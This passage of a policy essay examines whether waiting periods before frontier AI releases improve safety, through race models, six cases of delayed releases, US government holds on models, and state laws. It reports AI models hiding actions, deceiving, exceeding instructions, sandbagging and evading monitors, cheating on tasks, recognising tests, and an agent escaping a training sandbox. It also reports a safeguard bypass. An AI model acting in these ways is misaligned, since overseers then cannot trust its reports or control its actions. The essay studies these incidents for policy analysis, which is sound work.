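An interval is much more likely to work in this version of the game. Neither company wants to break the rule if it expects the other to obey, so the rule works mainly by assuring each company that the other will. If a second careless company added another 8 points of danger for both, each would do better to check whatever its rival did.

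*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race to build superintelligence is a stag hunt if people take the danger seriously. Agreeing not to build becomes a stable outcome once the chance of disaster passes a threshold, which depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with how good winning would be. The threshold is 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if it is only as bad as winning is good. One reader pointed out that leaders who hope superintelligence will let them live almost forever may value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold.

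The essay is about whether to build superintelligence at all. Its reasoning supports a wait before release only if a company that skipped the wait would put itself in serious danger. That might be true of a model that could escape human control. It is much less obviously true of a model that helps criminals break into computers, because outsiders would suffer most of the damage.

### One company's restraint and the number of rivals

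Gan's calculations suggest that one company slowing down alone would reduce the chance of catastrophe only about a quarter as much as a common rule would. If all three companies race, they get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule slowed them all to the pace that best served them jointly, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. If only one company slowed to that pace, its two rivals would cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance would fall to 57%.

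The common rule in this comparison limits research, whereas a rule that covered only releases would leave the companies free to work as fast as before. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit their speed, so in the model each company still gains as much by going faster.

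Adding developers makes the race harder to slow. In Gan's main case, each company would put 11% of its computing power into research if there were two companies, 50% if there were three, and 95%, the most the model allows, if there were four. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that having more firms shifts the industry's resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number, firms race even though they expect a net loss from reaching AGI. A heavy review process might weaken the race by driving out smaller developers, but the few that remained would have more power.

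### Which assumptions matter most

Whether companies race depends largely on how much a lead is worth. In the invented game, the companies skip their checks because a month's lead is worth 5 points and skipping loses them only 1. If a month's lead were worth less than 1 point, both would do the checks without any rule. Askell and colleagues accept that being first may bring little advantage in AI, since a later company can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research. In Gan's model, a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize by 2.5 against each rival, but Gan chose that figure to make the companies race at the assumed speed rather than measuring it in real markets.

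*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a leading country and one that lags behind, shows how the reward for haste can shrink when the technology is unpredictable. A player that races multiplies its odds of beating a cautious rival by e^B, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and

B = (1 − s) / σ

Here s is the level of safety the racing player keeps, which the paper sets at 0.85, and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. Between evenly matched players, racing raises the chance of winning from 50% to 73% if σ is 0.15, but only to 56% if σ is 0.6, because a small head start matters less when luck plays a larger part.

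However, large financial commitments may make a company care more about a month's delay than its market share alone would suggest. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it over many years.

Many of the models of the race also treat rivals as identical. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, has two players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate and cannot invest more in it. Some real developers are further ahead than others, so the same rule could barely affect one and put another under great pressure to cut corners during training.

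Finally, all these models assume that companies calculate their interests well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people behave. Paired participants raced each other, choosing in each round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate payoff but raised the player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last.

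The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In a later analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had just made one. They also tended to take more risks when they were behind, though this result was weaker. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the participants were not leaders of AI companies.

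If developers behave in the same way, a fine for skipping checks might affect them less than the invented game predicts, because they would watch their rivals more closely than their own risks. One developer's early launch could also prompt others to launch early, even when they would do better to wait.

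## Releases that developers chose to delay

Since 2019, OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen to delay the release of at least six models, for between four weeks and most of a year, although no rule required them to. Outsiders know about these delays mainly from what the companies chose to publish. Even so, these cases are the most direct evidence on whether time before release improves decisions about releasing a model.

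### Three early cases

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first published only the smallest of four versions. The model could continue a short prompt with several coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model* (2026) describes the reason given at the time as "safety and security concerns". OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

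OpenAI used the time to study misuse with outside groups. Researchers at Cornell University measured how credible readers found the model's text, and a group at the Middlebury Institute examined whether extremists could adapt the model for propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time. By November it had found no strong evidence of misuse. But two researchers from Brown University had published a replica of the full model in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing, so withholding the original gave little protection in the last two months.

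The delay let OpenAI look for misuse of GPT-2's smaller versions before it published the full model's weights, which it could never recall. The model did not change in the meantime. Looking for misuse first is sensible with an open-weight model, even when the developer finds little.

In March 2023, Anthropic said that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. It began offering Claude to customers that month, when it thought the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

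Claude's delay is the only one of the six whose stated purpose was to avoid feeding a race between AI companies. The race began anyway when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and other companies hurried to respond. Releasing Claude earlier might have set off the same rush some months sooner, in which case the delay gave everyone a little more time, but nobody can check this. Outsiders learned of the decision only when the delay was ending.

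OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, on 14 March 2023. It described the work done during those months in a system card, a published report on a model's abilities, risks and tests. More than 50 outside specialists looked for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI used their findings to train the model further and build filters. Meanwhile, OpenAI's staff used GPT-4 for programming, sales and customer support.

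OpenAI reported that the released version of GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for forbidden content. Because GPT-3.5 was a different model, this figure mixes the effect of the safety work with that of other changes. The system card has a better comparison because it shows responses from the same model before and after the safety work, although OpenAI chose the examples. In one, an early version of GPT-4 suggested ways to kill many people with only a dollar, and the released version refused.

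In February 2023, five weeks before the interval ended with GPT-4's official release, Microsoft put a version of the model into its Bing search engine. The chatbot threatened some users and told another that it loved them, and within two weeks Microsoft had limited the length of conversations. A developer that delays its own release for months can still lose much of the benefit if a partner launches first.

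### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, after its staff had been using the model for six weeks. The company published a 244-page *System Card* (2026) with the announcement but did not intend to release the model to the public. It instead gave access to members of Project Glasswing, its limited-release programme. *The Deferral Trap*, published at the University of Maryland, describes the aim as letting defenders get ahead of the model's offensive abilities before less responsible groups had an equivalent.

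Delaying the public release did not limit internal use. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum post, reproduces a passage in which Anthropic reports that it had come to use the model "quite broadly", often with wider permissions and less human supervision than earlier models. The company trusted it more because it was usually more reliable. In rare cases, however, the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions sometimes seemed to hide what they had done. Critics who fear a growing gap between internal and public use can cite this expansion, but Anthropic also learned about the reckless behaviour partly from early internal use, before any outside customer had encountered it.

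Anthropic first released a model of this class to the public on 9 June, fifteen weeks after its staff got Mythos Preview. The released model was a successor to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of it. According to *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, the public version has safeguards meant to block searches for software flaws, while trusted organisations can use a version without them.

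By June, Anthropic no longer had to choose between giving everyone the full cyber abilities and giving most people nothing. It might have reached the same arrangement without a delay, and *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the company should have released Mythos Preview soon after training. Still, the arrangement directly addresses the problem that led Anthropic to withhold the model.

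Rivals kept developing their own systems. OpenAI had deployed its first model with "High" cyber capability in February, and on 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, delaying the wider release at the government's request. At about the same time, 360, a Chinese cybersecurity company, announced a tool that it said matched Mythos. If 360 was right, Glasswing's members had less than three months after the April announcement before the first foreign equivalent appeared.

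Whether they used those months well depends on how many flaws they repaired. In April, 99% of the serious flaws were still unrepaired. Anthropic could make Glasswing far easier to judge by publishing the share still unrepaired on 9 June and how long a typical repair took to reach the people running the software.

### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI's first delay of an Astra model was much shorter. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in the model. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days later. The delay lasted 19 working days, close to the 20 that some testing standards suggest. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing work on a model specifically over cyber concerns.

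OpenAI spent some of the delay testing whether Astra had reached the Critical level, which it could not at first rule out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. The company worried that Astra's training data might have included those flaws, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate assessments led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the underlying computer. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

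The company also strengthened its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then built "honeypot" tests to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task, using the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra did in none.

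These figures don't measure how much the 27 days contributed, because they compare two different models. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed its pretraining, well before the final tests. The monitoring that the company added for outside customers has a clearer link to the delay. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company based this monitoring on the system it uses for its own staff, and that experience with internal deployment shaped the safeguards for release.

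Internal work slowed but did not stop. OpenAI paused activities that fell short of its new security rules and resumed them one by one, moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. It required new alignment tests before internal use, then a period of restricted use before staff could use Astra more widely as a coding assistant. On 28 August, six days before the public release, OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement learning run it had paused. That run was for future versions of Astra, so their training was already under way at the launch.

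In the second case, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. It confirmed the decision on 28 September. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. Beaumont reported that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns.

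OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. EconoTimes reported that the new model also had the Critical cyber rating. OpenAI had therefore waited for a model it trusted more, not a weaker one. Comparing both models' results on the same tests for deception and for exceeding instructions would show most directly what those weeks achieved.

### What the six cases can show

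| Model | Time held back | Stated reason | What the company did meanwhile | Internal use | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Almost nine months in 2019, with releases in stages | Fake news, spam and abuse | Studied misuse and detection with outside groups | Yes | Two researchers published a replica in August |
| First Claude | From spring 2022 to March 2023 | Avoiding faster AI progress | Safety research | Yes, for research | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
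| GPT-4 | Seven months, to March 2023 | Making the model safer | Tests by outside specialists, further training, filters | Yes, for ordinary work | Anthropic released Claude on the same day |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Fifteen weeks from staff access to the public release of a successor | Cyberattacks | Gave partners access so that they could repair software | Yes, and growing | OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, and 360 announced a similar tool |
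| GPT-6 Astra | 27 days from the announced slowdown to release | Possible Critical cyber capability | Tests, stronger safeguards, monitoring for customers | Yes, where it met new security rules | Anthropic was already selling Fable 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released; a successor followed after about seven weeks | Deception and exceeding instructions | Paused training of its most capable models and closed a security gap | Unclear | The heads of rival companies were calling for a slower pace |

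None of these cases has a comparison group. Measuring the effect of GPT-4's seven-month delay would require a second GPT-4, released in August 2022 without the extra work. The lack of disasters after delayed releases is weak evidence that the delays helped, since models released quickly have mostly not caused disasters either. Delays that look unnecessary in hindsight are also hard to judge. GPT-2 turned out to do little harm, but OpenAI could not have been sure of that in February 2019.

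Companies also decide which delays to disclose. A developer gains a reputation for responsibility when it announces that it has held back a dangerous model, but it has less reason to mention a delay caused by a failed training run. A list built from announcements will therefore overrepresent delays that reflect well on the company. It will also leave out models that a developer rushed out after someone at the company had argued for waiting.

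Commercial motives are hard to separate from the stated ones, because calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The company gave a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities and planned to give approved defenders wider access later. This kept the abilities from attackers but also introduced them to likely buyers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would block some of defenders' legitimate work on repairing flaws.

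A shortage of computing power could have given OpenAI less to lose by waiting. In the same month that it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the company had too little capacity to accept new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT tier, and a popular new model would have added to the demand. The timing was also convenient because the announcement came one day before executives of AI companies were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to show that it could control its models. None of this shows that the safety concern was false, since a company can have both a real worry and a good commercial reason to act on it.

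Rivals' attitudes may have mattered too. On 12 September, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei had asked the industry to slow its progress and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed. OpenAI cancelled its release sixteen days later. If each company would prefer to wait as long as the others do, as in a stag hunt, such statements make waiting less risky. But they do not oblige any company to hold back a particular model, and critics suggested that market position had prompted Amodei's appeal as much as safety had. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of trying to concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic.

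### How long testers get and what they miss

Developers delayed a few models but released others faster. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from several months in the past. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. The same month, METR wrote that it had evaluated o3, then OpenAI's leading model, in a relatively short time, and that more effort would probably have drawn better performance from the model.

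The GPT-4 tester's remark is a reason to doubt any short fixed wait. If testers need two months to discover how to get a dangerous ability out of a model, they will usually miss it in a test of 20 working days. Automation helps most with questions that people have already written down, because a computer can repeat thousands of them overnight. It helps less with the slow work of finding out which questions to ask, although developers now also use models to search for new weaknesses.

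By late 2026, OpenAI required models to pass more checks before release. According to its November account of how it manages risk, the company requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before internal deployment and again before public release. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI believes requiring stronger evidence slows its releases but gives it more confidence to proceed.

The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes OpenAI's tests in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before staff can use a model for ordinary work, OpenAI checks for particular failures, such as evading a security restriction, and replays records of past coding tasks to see how the model tends to behave. Before public release, it runs more safety tests and reviews the alerts that monitors raised during internal use. Outsiders test the most capable models, and in November OpenAI also began letting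 a few assessors work inside the company. A release now waits until OpenAI decides that the tests have produced enough evidence.

Longer tests help less if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI checks models' written reasoning for what it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. Sometimes the model acts on that reasoning in a way that distorts the test result. OpenAI can count only the cases where the model writes the thought down. It revised Astra's system card six days after the release to make this limit clearer, and added that observing no misbehaviour in some tests did not establish that the model was reliable.

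A little arithmetic shows how far a perfect score falls short of proof. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each of n independent tests. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives, approximately,

p = 3 / n

After 1,000 clean tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million tasks. With 10,000 clean tests, that limit would fall to 0.03%. But the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it recognises the tests and behaves better in them, even a very large number of clean results can't establish a limit on its failure rate in use.

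OpenAI's other findings about Astra suggest that this problem may grow. Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it included less incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it, and when they asked it to carry out sabotage, it sometimes evaded the monitors. These were artificial situations, and in ordinary tests Astra broke fewer rules than its predecessor. The delay gave OpenAI time to discover and publish the weakness but did not remove it, and OpenAI judged the model safe enough to release anyway.

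Outside testers found problems in other models. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI seemed to be detecting such behaviour, but warned that later models might hide it better. The American government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its public release, reportedly because Amazon had found a way around the safeguards meant to stop the model from searching for flaws. Anthropic had not prevented this through its own testing, but the company and the government developed a better block in less than three weeks. Supporters of early release could fairly cite this as a fault that was found and fixed after outsiders got access to the model.

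In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic later raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It had become less certain after developers disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, including the four that it had found in its own old transcripts. Anthropic already had those transcripts, but more time would not have helped until another company's accident gave it a reason to search them.

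### Where the time made a difference

The clearest improvement in the record is how quickly OpenAI notices that a model has escaped its limits. Engineers saw unauthorised traffic from the Hugging Face agents in May 2026 but did not understand it until July. During its slowdown in August, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which capable models used tools. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task found a gap in the training environment's DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later.

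Staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. In August, OpenAI had set a rule that teams handling its most serious alerts should pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The agent had also got through barriers that OpenAI had spent the summer rebuilding. During the training pause that followed, the company added two independent layers to block the route the agent had used. It also set up a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

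OpenAI gained all this by interrupting work inside the company. If it had postponed only Astra's public release and continued training, the agents would have kept working behind the old barriers. The company moved further in this direction on the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would apply months before there was a product to release.

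Time spent changing a model has also had visible effects, as the two versions of GPT-4 show. A limited release can clearly help people find flaws in others' software, though for Glasswing the number of flaws fixed matters more than the number found. The study of GPT-2's misuse produced a detector and some useful research, but its main finding was that people had not misused the model much.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge a review partly by how many decisions it changed. By that measure, GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest case, because OpenAI had planned a launch for the following month and dropped it. OpenAI changed its decision because it had a bad result and a standard it was willing to apply. Without such a standard, a longer wait might have ended in the same launch a few weeks later.

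There is much less sign of the wider deliberation that some supporters want, in which people outside the company consider whether they want a model at all. OpenAI did ask outsiders one question of this kind before it released GPT-4. It recruited expert forecasters to predict how the launch's timing and publicity would affect the race between developers, and they expected a further six-month delay to slow the race. OpenAI published the forecast in GPT-4's system card on the day it released the model.

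## Government powers to hold back a release

In June 2026 the United States government delayed two frontier models within two weeks, one with an export-control letter and the other with a request. It had no law written for delaying releases. California, New York and the European Union have laws on frontier AI, but these mostly require developers to publish or report information and let them choose the release date. The European Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model.

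### The executive order of June 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order on frontier models that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

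Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for these models. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners, who would receive the model before the public. The order sets no length for the partners' access. The public could therefore wait much longer than a month, or hardly at all if the developer gave the government only two days.

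BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that an earlier draft, from May, gave the government more time, up to 90 days, and that some in the industry wanted 14. According to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, Trump dropped the longer period after industry leaders argued that it would slow American AI relative to China. The difference could matter a good deal, because the tester who said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months would have found them within 90 days but not within 30.

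The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, so it gives officials no new power to block a model. It leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, including any that could be used to block one.

Developers face no penalty for staying out. But *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm's analysis by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, warns that those that do may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources. The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so the order might not cover a model that is dangerous mainly because it could help design biological weapons. The order does not restrict what a developer does with the model internally.

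### A framework the public cannot read

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials went through it with selected companies the next day. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it.

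Outsiders know about the framework mostly from leaks. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. The exemption leaves out the models for which a wait before release matters most, since a developer can never recall them.

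Officials encouraged companies to share models that were as close to public release as possible. The government learns more about what customers will get by testing a nearly finished model, but by then the company will have planned its launch and its staff may have been using the model for weeks.

Axios also reported that "employees" would have limited access to a model during the 30 days, but did not say whose. If they are the developer's employees, the framework would restrict internal deployment before a release, which no other American rule does. They may well be the government's, because the June order called for protection against "insider risk" when officials received a model.

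The companies at the meeting accepted the arrangement, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller developers objected to the secrecy. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for the records, and that month the government handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says these revealed the framework only "very partly". The government also reached an agreement with the nonprofit that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents.

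Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot check whether a company has followed the framework or what test result would lead officials to object. They also have reason to ask how independent the testers are. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to a White House office. The centre, formerly called CAISI and now CAISSI, had tested both models that the government delayed in June.

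### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. The American government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped the company test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite the safeguards, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

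At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required the company to obtain a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time allowed for compliance at about 90 minutes. The Miami Herald reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

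Americans lost access to the models because Anthropic could not tell which users were American, even though the letter did not forbid Americans to use them. A developer that could reliably check nationality might have kept its American customers, and its American staff could have continued using the model for research.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company thought one narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and argued that no frontier developer could release a new model under that standard. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) supports this view with later tests. It reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and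 the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

The government explained itself much less fully. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), from another law firm, Mayer Brown, finds a factual basis for the government's fear that foreign military intelligence services might use the models, which reportedly have offensive abilities. But it reports no known precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

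On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted certain partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

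The suspension therefore led to a fix for one technique that, by Anthropic's account, had given users nothing they could not get elsewhere. A more useful side effect may have been that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. The proposed scale takes into account how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily others could discover it. A regulator could use such a scale to decide in advance which findings should delay a release.

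The settlement included no such rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter listed three promises from Anthropic: to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane points out that the letter did not define what would justify reimposing the controls and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

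### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when it announced the model on 26 June. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the model to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to about 20 partners.

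The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days later. The Commerce Department approved the launch after its testing centre ran further tests, according to The Decoder. The government's stated concern was cybersecurity (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

OpenAI cooperated despite its complaints about the process, and called the arrangement a short-term step towards a wider release. Sam Altman was warmer at the public launch, calling the government's technical abilities "impressive" and saying the company had made "many changes" after discussions with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The delay was useful if some of those changes fixed dangers that OpenAI's own tests had missed, but Altman's remark does not show whether they did.

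OpenAI waited even though no letter compelled it to. It had just seen the government take a rival's model offline, and it needed the same department's goodwill. But Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been working with officials since before the Anthropic letter, so fear of similar treatment cannot be the whole explanation.

### The charge of licensing without a statute

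The R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, said the Fable letter imposed the same mandatory preclearance that Trump's order had disclaimed ten days earlier. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the action as the worst kind of licensing system, because the government acted after the release and without a formal test or an agreed threshold. The article also left open the possibility of a political motive, given the government's earlier quarrel with Anthropic. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) described the action as requiring a licence to distribute a model publicly.

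After the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, the Center for AI Safety reported, which gives the critics some support. But the order ruled out only a licensing system created under its own authority. The letter relied instead on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so its legality depends on whether that law applies to a person using an AI model over the internet.

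Just Security notes that Commerce regularly sends private letters of this kind to companies that export chips to China. The law is harder to apply to a hosted model, because people can use it without being sent the model. American rules treat giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", but a Fable user receives only answers to requests and doesn't see the model's weights or code.

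The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to say that Anthropic releases the technology by giving access to Fable. The export-control bureau decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not enough to count as a release. Mayer Brown cites three earlier opinions from the bureau, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. It also notes that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access. The bill suggests that the bureau does not already have that power.

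The government might answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, by training another model on its answers. The Harvard Law Review counters that, for ordinary software, the rules do not treat sharing the runnable version of a program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to strike down the directive.

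If the critics are right, the government could still use export controls to stop a developer from sending a model's weights abroad or letting foreign employees handle them, but it could not lawfully use the controls to stop the developer from offering the model to customers online, which is how most closed models reach the public.

In the same statement, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block releases if a statute made the process transparent, fair and clear and tied it to technical facts. Amodei's plan for mandatory testing, published the same month, would need such a statute.

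### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe to what extent outside evaluators took part. The law does not require developers to wait between publishing this information and releasing the model.

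SB 53 also makes some of companies' own promises enforceable, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that promises in its framework to hold back a dangerous model until its safeguards are ready can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it breaks that promise. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause even if rivals did not. The fine is also small for companies that spent more than $100 million training each leading model of 2024.

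SB 53 covers internal deployment mainly through reporting. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send California's emergency services office summaries of how it has assessed that risk, normally every three months. A model could do almost three months of AI research before the office received the first summary, and the office has no power to stop the research.

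New York came closer to making release conditional on safety. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban could have held back a model indefinitely, but the developer would have judged the risk first, and a court might have reviewed that judgement only after the harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that the legislature replace much of it with rules close to California's, and the ban was dropped.

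The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days under most circumstances in California. A new state office will oversee developers, and the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Faster reports would help officials react to an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, but they don't add time between building a model and releasing it.

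### The European Union

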